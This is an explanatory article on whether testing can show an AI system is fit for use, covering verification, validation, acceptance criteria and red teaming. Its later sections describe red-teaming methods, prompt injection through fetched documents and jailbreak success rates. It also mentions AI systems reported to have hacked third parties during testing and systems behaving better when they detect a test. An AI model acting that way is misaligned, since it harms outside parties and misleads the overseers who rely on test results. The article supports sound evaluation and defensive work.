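# Whether testing can establish that an AI system is fit for its intended use

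## What testing is and what fitness for use means

Testing an AI system means running it under specified, repeatable conditions and measuring defined characteristics of what it does. Developers test systems before releasing them, buyers test them before installing them, and regulators may ask for the results before a product goes on sale. Whoever then decides whether the system may do a particular job needs to know how it will behave with real users and on inputs nobody has seen yet, but test results describe how it behaved during testing. A system's intended use is the stated task, users, affected people and operating conditions for which someone approves it. Whether test results can establish that a system is fit for that use is an old question in software engineering, and AI has made it harder to answer.

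Approvers sometimes state publicly whether an AI system is fit for use before the evidence exists. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether such a promise can be kept depends on the reasoning that connects test results to behaviour in the field.

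### Four terms

Engineers use "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" loosely, and sometimes as a single phrase. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes them. It takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, and bases its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family of standards for conformity assessment.

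| Term | Meaning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any documented judgement of whether, or how far, a system meets stated criteria | Criteria and a clear method, in numbers or in words |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure | A characteristic precise enough to measure |
| Verification | Evaluation that checks whether a system meets its written specification | A specification |
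| Validation | Evaluation that checks whether a system meets the needs of a particular intended use | Knowledge of the use, its context and the organisation's requirements |

Testing is thus a method that can serve two purposes, verification and validation. An evaluator can also serve either purpose by other means, such as inspecting documents or interviewing users. At the end of July 2026, NIST had still issued only the outline of the standard, not a full draft. But the definitions are unlikely to change much, since they come largely from existing ISO vocabulary.

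For an approver, the most important distinction is between verification and validation. Suppose a hospital orders a system that summarizes discharge letters for family doctors. The specification says that each summary must be at most 150 words, name every diagnosis in the letter and add none. A tester runs a thousand letters through the system and finds no violations, so verification has succeeded. But family doctors read these summaries mainly to learn which medicines the hospital has stopped or started. The specification doesn't mention medicines, and the summaries often leave them out, so the system would fail validation as unfit for its intended use.

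The fault in this case lies in the specification. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical-device software, therefore defines validation to include confirming that specifications conform to user needs and intended uses. At a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969, a participant named Oestreicher had already remarked that however precisely people try to specify a system, the finished product turns out not to be exactly what they want. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is a current example. Its developers publish it with a software package whose tests check that the code follows the specification, but not whether applying the framework improves any outcome, which nobody has yet evaluated independently.

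Validation also needs someone who knows how the system will be used, and with AI that person often isn't the one who understands the system. According to NIST, a model's developer rarely sees how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

### Finding failures, counting them and assuring quality

"Testing" can refer to quite different activities, one of which is looking for failures. For the discharge letters, a tester doing this chooses awkward inputs, such as a letter that rules out cancer in a double negative, and checks whether the summary reverses the meaning. Red teaming is the deliberately hostile form of this work. One bad summary proves that the failure mode exists, but it doesn't show how often doctors would encounter it, because the tester picked the letter for its awkwardness. For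 the same reason, a week of probing that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is low.

To estimate how often the system fails, testers need a representative sample of the letters it will ordinarily handle. If six summaries out of a thousand omit a diagnosis, the estimated failure rate is 0.6% for similar letters and that version of the system. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting AI agents into organisations, warns that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. The rate here would be 0.6% whether the missing diagnoses were of hay fever or cancer, although omitting cancer is far more serious.

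Quality assurance provides justified confidence that future performance will be acceptable. It uses both kinds of result, but it also needs facts that running the system cannot reveal, such as what the supplier does when it changes the model, who reads the summaries, and whether anyone would notice a bad one. *AI-GRACE* reserves "assurance" for the evaluations an organisation specifies before deployment or a material change, each with its claim, test method, acceptance criterion (the measurable condition for passing) and population. FDA instead refers to a "level of confidence" that the device meets all requirements and user expectations, and calls for more work where the safety risk is higher. It acknowledges that a developer cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough.

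### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement about the limits of testing is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The report of the 1969 NATO conference prints it directly after an argument by fellow computer scientist Alan Perlis that much of the complexity of programs is spurious, and that a number of test cases, properly studied, "will exhaust the testing problem". Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970, dated August 1969) gives a longer version of the statement and the argument for it.

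The argument starts from one small component, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Each integer can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra put the machine's speed at 2^14 multiplications a second, so testing them all would take 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years. (The *Notes* give a rougher figure of more than 10,000.) Faster hardware has not made exhaustive testing practical. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish the 27-bit set in about seven months, but it would need around 10^22 years for the 64-bit integers now in common use, and a multiplier is far simpler than a program.

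The remaining option is to test a sample, but any feasible sample covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra observed that the multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications during its lifetime. We still require it to get every possible multiplication right, because we do not know in advance which ones it will perform. Larger programs are less likely to be correct. If each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly p^N, so a thousand components at 99.9% each give about 37%.

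He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box. One has to look inside and reason that if certain cases work, the others must work too. Lucas, of IBM's Vienna laboratory, gave the conference the example of an error in how a compiler allocated storage. The compiler's writers and IBM's product test had both missed it, but an attempt to prove the mechanism correct exposed it.

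The remark does not hold for a function with few enough inputs to test them all, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The remark also concerns correctness on every input, which is more than many approvers ask for. A hospital that can accept a small share of poor summaries wants to know how large that share is, and sampling can help estimate it.

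### What AI changes

Dijkstra called sampling from a black box hopelessly inadequate, and his alternative was to examine the program's internal structure. This is mostly impossible for a system that has learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote rules that can be read. NIST states that formal verification of large models (mathematical proof that they meet a specification) is not generally achievable. According to Richard and colleagues, even the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret their internal mechanisms, and rely mainly on observing what a model does with selected inputs, which is the kind of sampling Dijkstra criticised.

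The specification also becomes less detailed. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes the evaluation dataset (the inputs on which the company judges a system's answers) as the main place where anyone specifies acceptable behaviour. If so, passing the test is nearly the same as meeting the specification, and a need that the dataset's makers forgot, like the medicines in the discharge letters, is missing from both.

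Richard and colleagues report that repeated runs of a language model can also differ substantially, even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. Testing every input once would therefore not be enough, even if there were few inputs. The variation compounds in agents because each step feeds into the next, so an early difference can change the rest of the run.

A wide range of inputs also makes a system harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, contrasts general-purpose models with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Nobody can formally verify that classifier either, but its inputs and outputs are narrow and people understand its risks, so writing test requirements for it is fairly straightforward. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and its makers find it hard to predict what it can do. Agents are harder still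 to test because they fetch documents and query databases while they run. Part of their input therefore does not exist when the tester designs the test, and a fetched document may contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

The model is one part of a deployed system, which also includes prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and the people who work with it. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (the model with its memory, its tools and the software loop that drives it) and the assembly of agents and operators inside an organisation. Evidence about one level may not apply to the next. They cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Safeguards can have the opposite effect and make a system safer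 than its model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a system with added protections often behaves differently from the bare model. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model, so its findings would not describe the system's security because they leave out the infrastructure.

### Three views of what tests can settle

In the hospital example, a new version of the summariser might do well on a large and realistic test, including on medicines, while its supplier keeps poor records of how it changes the software. People who accept everything above can still disagree about whether to approve it.

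Some hold that enough representative testing can establish that a system is fit for its use. Perlis held this of ordinary programs, adding that the problem is to isolate the right test cases, not to prove the algorithm. The position is strongest where some failures are tolerable, because a failure rate measured on realistic inputs bears directly on what users will experience, while good records are at best an indirect sign of it. Recent writers lean towards this position but do not go as far. *AI-GRACE* puts great weight on tests of the assembled system before deployment, and allows for redesign, a narrower scope or a refusal to deploy if a test fails. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing as a pillar of US policy, arguing that AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic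 AI, does not claim that passing such tests would be enough. Critics of the position object that someone has to know what the use will look like for the tests to be representative, and that the system has to stay as it was on the day of the test.

Richard and colleagues treat a test result as evidence that supports a conclusion only when combined with an argument. To justify confidence in a system, a team needs a claim about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in the field. Engineers call this combination an assurance case. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions on which established methods rest, including that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process and that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system. They conclude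 that agents weaken all eight. A team could then complete every required test and still lack a good reason to expect the same behaviour in service, although the tests may still support narrower claims, such as one about a bounded set of missions. On this view, the hospital should ask why a result for this version would hold for the next. The reviewers inferred most of their finding about agents from the properties of agents and methods, ran no experiments, and could see only public documents.

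Others put sound processes and monitoring ahead of any test before release, and would worry most about the supplier's records. In its guidance, FDA tells developers to concentrate on preventing defects rather than try to "test quality into" finished code. It considers testing necessary but in most cases "not sufficient to establish confidence that the software is fit for its intended use". FDA's later *Computer Software Assurance* replaced only the earlier guidance's section on production and quality-system software, so that passage still stands. FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical-device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242, a change made after the product's first release introduced the defect, so no test of the original version could have caught it.

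The figures concern conventional code, but AI systems and their surroundings also change after release. NIST (2026) announced in June a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Richard and colleagues partly agree with this position. They argue that some evidence about agents can arise only in service, so the decision to deploy a system is a continuing one. But monitoring can detect a failure only after it has happened, and by then a family doctor may have acted on the summary.

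## Stating the intended use and the acceptance criteria

Approvers first need a written statement of what the system is for, whether they rely mainly on tests, on an argument built around those tests or on the supplier's processes. A supplier's description is often too vague to serve as that statement. For example, two testers who read "an AI assistant that helps clinics prioritise patient messages" could run entirely different tests and both report success.

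The large clinic in this example and all its figures are invented. It receives 1,000 patient messages a day in English and 150 in other languages. In each group 2% are urgent, meaning the patient needs attention the same day. That makes 20 urgent messages a day in English and 3 in other languages. Nurses currently read the messages in order of arrival and miss 3% of the urgent ones. The clinic wants a system that marks urgent messages as they arrive, so that nurses can read those first. It will accept the system only if the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages.

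### Writing a use that someone can test

An *AI-GRACE* assessment begins with a charter that states the intended outcomes, the people affected, the limits on actions and data, and a credible alternative, such as conventional software or a service that people deliver. The clinic's charter, with a few items added, might look like this.

| Item | The clinic's statement | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
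| Task | Mark each written message as urgent or not urgent | Marks match the judgement of two doctors using a written definition of "urgent" |
| Users | Triage nurses without technical training | Nurses understand the marks and act on them |
| People affected | Patients, including those who write in other languages | The system meets the limit on misses in each language group |
| Operating conditions | 1,150 messages a day, twice that after holidays, many with spelling mistakes | Marks appear within five minutes at 2,300 messages a day |
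| Excluded uses | Replying to patients; judging photographs | The software sends every message with a photograph straight to a nurse |
| Foreseeable misuse | Patients exaggerate to get a faster answer; nurses stop reading unmarked messages | False alarms stay within the limit on exaggerated messages; nurses still open the unmarked ones |
| Consequences of errors | A miss delays treatment; a false alarm costs a nurse a minute or two | Separate limits on misses and false alarms |
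| Baseline | Nurses miss 3% of urgent messages | The system does better than nurses on the same messages |

The task needs a definition of the right answer, which can be hard to write. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, and compared its labels with those of human coders. One MP had asked for support for women facing violence from their partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the set-ups put the question under law and crime, but the other three set-ups chose social welfare, which is also a fair reading. A message about chest pain that comes and goes could divide the clinic's doctors in the same way. Unless the clinic decides beforehand how to settle such disagreements, the tester will be measuring agreement with whichever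 doctor labelled the message.

Exclusions must be enforced as well as stated. *AI-GRACE* gives the example of a policy restricting access to protected data, which an authorization check must enforce whenever an agent requests the data. It recommends that, where feasible, the most consequential prohibitions hold regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. For the clinic, ordinary software should therefore divert the photographs before they reach the model, and a tester can check this by sending some.

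The baseline is easy to leave out because everyone at the clinic already knows how the work is done today. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, guidance for Australian government bodies, recommends comparing an AI system with a reference system, such as manual processing or an earlier version of the software, when no comprehensive specification defines the expected output. The comparison works only if the clinic measures the nurses and the AI system in the same way. If the nurses' 3% came from patient complaints, it would leave out every miss that nobody complained about, and the AI system would look worse by comparison than it was.

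### Turning errors into limits

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the system marks correctly, would be a poor criterion here. A program that never marked anything as urgent would mark 1,127 of the 1,150 messages a day correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but would miss every patient who needed help.

A limit on misses alone is no better, because a program that marked every message would miss nothing but wouldn't help the nurses. The clinic therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, based on how many marked messages the nurses can read. If they have time for 80 a day, the 23 urgent ones leave room for 57 false alarms, or about 5% of the non-urgent messages.

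*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the UK public sector, recommends documenting such targets at the planning stage, for instance as precision and recall. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the system marks, which must exceed 99% at the clinic. Precision is the share of marked messages that are urgent, here about 29% (23 out of 80). This low precision is acceptable at the clinic because a false alarm wastes only a minute or two, while a missed urgent message may leave someone untreated overnight.

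The limit on misses also has to hold for each language group. Suppose the system misses 0.5% of urgent messages in English and 4% of those in other languages. Because most messages are in English, it would miss only 0.96% overall and pass. But patients writing in other languages would be worse off than with the nurses, if the nurses' 3% miss rate holds for them too.

A tester can check some of this without knowing the right answers. In metamorphic testing, which the Australian guidance also suggests, the tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, a faithful translation of an English message into Polish should get the same mark as the original, so if the marks differ, at least one is wrong.

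Systems that write text, such as the summariser of discharge letters, need criteria that allow for different wordings of the same answer. *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, suggests checking whether a response contains or excludes certain information. It adds that developers of conventional software often aim to pass 100% of test cases, but that a lower rate is likely to be acceptable for applications built on language models.

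*AI-GRACE* also calls for each requirement to state the workload, the version and how uncertainty is treated. The clinic's main criterion would then be that the version on offer, running inside the clinic's own message software at up to 2,300 messages a day, misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages in each language group, and that the test shows this with 95% confidence. The confidence level is included because a bad system can do well on a small test by chance. A system that misses 2% of urgent messages would have about a one in five chance of missing no more than one in a test of 150, which is an observed rate below 1%.

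### Why the criteria come before the results

Yorke's experiment illustrates how much the rules of a test can change its result. The default set-up agreed with the human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the 908 of 1,199 questions that all eight set-ups had labelled the same way, agreement rose to 79.0%, though no labels had changed. This also removed half of the questions about public lands. A team with a pass mark of 75% could have turned a fail into a pass by deciding afterwards that the disputed questions were unfair. The team could have done so in good faith, since removing ambiguous cases from a test is sometimes good practice.

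Choosing the measure after the test has a similar effect. If an unfit system has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent measures by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9^5). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would lie between 10% and 41%.

A reasonable objection to fixing criteria early is that early criteria are often wrong. The hospital that forgot about medicines would have gained nothing by holding to its specification, and teams may learn what matters only by looking at failures. *AI-GRACE* calls for teams to revisit earlier decisions when an evaluation exposes a problem. They can do this and keep most of the protection that early criteria give if they record the change and the reason for it, then test against the new criterion on messages they have not yet examined. It also helps to decide early what a bad result would lead to. *Governing AI-Enabled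 Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), has the assessor ask at the pilot stage what would cause the team to stop or redesign the system.

### NIST's draft method

In August 2026 the US standards institute published a draft method for planning an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the method puts its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST constructs a sample assessment in the draft to illustrate the approach. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*,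 lists the four stages, and at the clinic they might run as follows:

1. Articulate and organize. The clinic states what it wants to know, for example whether the system would miss fewer urgent messages than the nurses in every language its patients use.
2. Define and construct. It decides to measure misses, false alarms and delay, and prepares a set of labelled past messages, a translation check and a supervised trial with nurses.
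3. Apply and measure. It runs these on the version it intends to install and records the results.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for the decision and what they leave open, such as how the system copes with a flu season if all the test messages came from the summer.

NIST gives no standard list of tests that every system must pass, because uses and risks vary too much. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, considers this flexibility part of the framework's value. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. But the flexibility also means that a clinic could set itself an undemanding objective, go through all four stages conscientiously and still approve a poor system.

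According to Marks, the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fixing criteria in advance carries this risk, since a criterion that a supplier knows about is a target. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. The clinic could also tell suppliers its limits but keep the test messages secret, so that suppliers can do well only by making their systems better at recognising urgent messages.

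### Thresholds in law and guidance

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to set acceptance criteria in advance. Under Article 9(8), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, providers must test these systems before putting them on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. The clinic's 1% limit is a probabilistic threshold because it restricts how often a failure may occur without ruling it out.

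The duty does not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, legislators have postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with certain uses, including some in employment and education. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the obligations apply from 2 August 2028.

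Recital 74 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy in light of the system's intended purpose, but it gives no figure. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. A provider therefore has a large say in both the purpose and the threshold. A reviewer can still ask whether the threshold suits the purpose, but the provider cannot answer that with test results alone.

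Yorke reports that the UK public-sector framework gives, as an illustration, a threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable by reviewers. Boban presents the framework as a common baseline for departments to adapt, and wants the rigour of testing to match the possible impact. Boban contrasts an assistant that corrects typos with an AI that diagnoses medical conditions. A threshold of 80% is defensible for the typo corrector, or for a tool whose draft letters an official always rewrites, because the user sees every output and loses only a little time on a bad one.

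At the clinic, meeting the same threshold would justify almost nothing. A fifth of 1,150 messages is 230, ten times the number of urgent ones, so a system could get every urgent message wrong and still pass. The result would also depend on how strict the reviewers were, and it would not show whether the nurses already do better.

Raising the required accuracy doesn't solve the problem. CDDO's operating model sets minimum accuracies of 70%, 85%, 92% and 95% for four tiers of risk, with triage in the third, and departments need a governance board's approval to relax them. On messages in their natural mix, the program that never marks anything would meet even the 95% minimum. CDDO warns that "high accuracy" is not a control, and adds three further limits, one of them on the gap in accuracy between protected groups. In the top tier that gap may be at most 3 percentage points. Applied to the clinic's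 language groups, this limit wouldn't rule out the system that misses 0.5% of urgent messages in English and 4% in other languages. If its false alarms were equally common in both groups, the gap in accuracy would be 0.07 points, because only one message in fifty is urgent.

The clinic can support its choice of threshold by describing the errors that threshold allows. With the nurses' miss rate of 3%, the clinic overlooks about 250 urgent messages a year. At 1% it would overlook about 84. Whether 84 is acceptable depends on how ill those patients are likely to be, what a better system would cost and whether a nurse would notice the message later anyway. Test results can inform that judgement, but the people responsible for the clinic have to make it.

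### Models without a single use

The clinic's supplier may well have built the system on a general-purpose language model whose developer has never seen a message to a clinic. Neither the developer nor the clinic can easily write the statement of intended use alone.

On one view, fitness must then be judged separately for each use. *AI-GRACE* points out that the same language model can support an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them, and that evaluating the model alone cannot determine whether either deployment is justified. The clinic's table supports this view, because the baseline, the people affected and the consequences of a miss all depend on where the model is deployed. A system that missed 2% of urgent messages would do better than this clinic's nurses but worse than nurses elsewhere who miss 1%.

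Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) ran a pilot in which organisations had real applications tested, and it also concluded that context determines which risks an organisation should care about. Although summarising text was a common task, performed by fifteen of the applications, nobody had the right test data ready, so people had to generate realistic and difficult cases with help from AI.

Deployments have much in common, so developers and public bodies can test widely shared abilities once. It would be wasteful for thousands of clinics to discover separately that a model reads Polish badly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft practices for such tests of language models and agents. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports on a NIST programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

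Some hazards are also shared across uses. Taylor, who wants public benchmarks for powerful systems, cites disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Breaking into another company's computers is unacceptable whether a system is used in a clinic, a bank or a school, and a clinic is not equipped to test for it.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because shared tests are more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. If a developer's results show that a model often misunderstands Polish, the clinic has good reason to choose another model or to send every Polish message straight to a nurse. If the results are good, the clinic still doesn't know how the finished system handles a worried parent's misspelt message about a rash, because no developer's benchmark contains messages from the clinic's patients.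 The clinic can ask the developer for results by language and by version, and use them to decide which systems to test for itself.

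## Searching for failures

Once the clinic has a candidate system, it can begin by trying to make the system fail. Finding a serious failure in the first week can save the cost of a long trial. One way to search is red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. The name comes from war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which they attack an organisation's systems as a real intruder would. AI developers use it more loosely, for almost any attempt to get unwanted output from a model.

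### From hazards to regression tests

The clinic first lists hazards, meaning the harms it wants to prevent and how they could happen. Most obviously, a patient with an emergency could be left waiting until the next day. The system might also show a nurse the wrong patient's records, or mark so many messages that nurses stop trusting it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, advise organisations to write down what a system must not do as well as what they want from it, because this often exposes hidden assumptions. The clinic can also use the list to see which hazards nobody has tried to trigger yet. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes covering the hazards in this way as the method's main objective.

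The choice of testers affects which failures are found. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises made public by developers and others. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay in areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Specialists went deeper, and two of the six cases involved six or seven months of testing. The clinic would want triage nurses, a security specialist and some patients who write in Polish as testers. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. A patient might object that the system recognises an emergency only when it is described in medical language, which a supplier's engineer might not consider a fault.

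Before testing starts, the clinic and the testers agree on scope and effort. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends the written "rules of engagement" that security teams already use. The clinic's rules would name the version to be tested, put real patient records off limits and specify whom to tell about a dangerous finding. They would also describe the attacker to imitate, since a patient who wants a faster answer has different means from a criminal who wants medical records. The clinic should also record the hours spent, the number of tries and the testers' access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

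Testers then write messages that they expect to confuse the system, and adjust their approach based on how it responds. They also run stress tests, which push the system past its normal conditions, for instance with 5,000 messages in a day or a broken connection to the patient records, to see whether nurses would notice that it had stopped working properly. In an automated search, one program generates or alters thousands of inputs and another picks out suspicious outputs for people to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the best current practice as a mix of automated and human work.

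For each failure, the testers record the exact input, the system's version and settings, the output and the number of tries it took, and then try to reproduce the failure. They rank failures by consequence, because ranking them by how often testers ran into them would put the easiest to find first. A missed stroke that took two days to find matters more than forty mislabelled requests for repeat prescriptions.

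After the supplier fixes a failure, the clinic stores the case as a regression test and runs it on every new version to check that the failure has not come back. A language model's output varies between runs, so one pass may be luck. If a failure occurs in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, but ten independent runs will miss it only about 11% of the time. The clinic should also store reworded and translated versions of each case, and withhold some of them from the supplier. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a model that refuses one wording of a harmful request may have learned only to recognise that wording.

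Majumdar and colleagues add that teams must check whether a fix causes new problems. If the supplier fixed missed chest pain by marking every message that contains the word "chest", false alarms could exceed the 57 a day that the nurses have time for. Running the whole set on a competitor's product is also worthwhile. Sinha and colleagues report that OpenAI patched a way of extracting training data after researchers disclosed it, yet Google later released models with the same vulnerability. The pass rate on regression tests is not an estimate of how well a system works, because the supplier has worked on exactly those cases.

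### What a search can prove

As with the discharge letters, one reproduced failure proves that the failure mode exists, but a search that finds none shows only that these testers didn't find one with the access and time they had.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew the same distinction after a December 2024 workshop with people from academia, government and the private sector. CSET (2025) advises treating red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. It observes that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

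A test that finds no failures can still be good evidence about how common they are. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts, the size of a widely used public set, in which no output is harmful. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model produces harmful output on 0.5% of such prompts as if it does so on 1%. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would produce five on average, though it would also prove that the model can do harm. For rarer failures, a test with no harmful output is much weaker evidence, since that result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

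These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, which they aren't in a skilled search. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the system's response to the last, has made one attempt to break it. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial and asks how often such a campaign succeeds against a system with a known fault. The clinic could measure this rate by having the supplier plant faults in some copies of the system.

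In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the clinic initially put the probability that its system was unsafe at 50%, a campaign that found no failure would lower it to 10%. If the campaign instead found a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, the same result would lower the probability only to 40%. The calculation makes a system look safer than it is if the system behaves better when it detects a test. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with known faults, but almost none publish how often their testers find those faults.

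### Attack success and ordinary failure

Testers often summarise a search by its attack success rate, the share of their attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard measure in the literature. It is different from the rate at which the system will fail in use, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the clinic's testers write difficult urgent messages and try them on two systems, and that one in a hundred urgent messages in ordinary use is of this kind.

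| Urgent messages missed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' difficult messages | 30% | 5% |
| Other urgent messages | 0.5% | 2% |
| All urgent messages in ordinary use | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The search makes B look six times better than A. In the clinic's inbox, however, A meets the 1% limit on missed urgent messages, while B misses twice that many. The bottom row depends on how common the difficult messages are. The testers ignored this when they wrote the messages, so the clinic needs a sample of ordinary messages to estimate it.

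*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON security conference, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. They attempted 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The failure rate in ordinary conversations with those models was almost certainly much lower.

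The success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each prompt, while the researchers scored the older one on a single output per prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

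A low failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance when people have a reason to cause the failure. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that attackers look for the weakest link in a system. If a certain phrase always got a message marked urgent, one patient could share it on a forum, and a failure that was rare before release would become common.

### Testing a model apart from its system

CSET found that most red-teaming exercises test a single model in isolation. It considers this understandable given testers' limited time, but many of the harms that worry people depend on more than the model. How much a language model helps a cyberattacker, for example, depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model leaves out. An application may also exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testing the model alone won't reveal failures caused by that exchange.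 At the clinic, a model might sort every test message correctly but later miss a patient's chest pain because the message software cut off the end of a long message.

Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and go further. They argue for red teaming the model, and for red teaming the whole system from the first idea through to retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In their view, developers who test only what they have already built miss much of the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan's assumptions early. They acknowledge that coordinating this would be hard, and they report no trial of the approach.

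This criticism predates both works. In 2023 Friedler and colleagues warned against using red teaming as a seal of approval, and noted that the fixed challenges at DEF CON did not let participants look for unanticipated failures. In January 2024 Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". In the six exercises they reviewed, they found vague goals and no common standard for reporting. Only three of the exercises had led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

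Newer work addresses some of these criticisms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team emulates real attacks on complete products. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, whose authors include three of the five people who wrote the "security theater" paper, sets out how AI testers can adopt threat models and reporting duties from computer security. Reporting has improved less. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

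### What a careful search can support

Searching for failures cannot certify that an AI system is safe, but it can support narrower claims, such as that one version is harder to break than another. Suppose a clinic hires twenty independent testers and randomly assigns ten to each version, with the same goals and one day each. Nine break the old version and three break the new one. If the versions were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The clinic could then say that the new version is harder for similar testers to break in a day, but not that it would be harder for a criminal with a month to try.

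CSET suggests including a version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the safeguards add. It also suggests comparing the prompts that defeat each version by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This would help researchers sort attacks, but a large edit distance doesn't necessarily mean an attack is difficult, since an attacker may copy the prompt from someone else.

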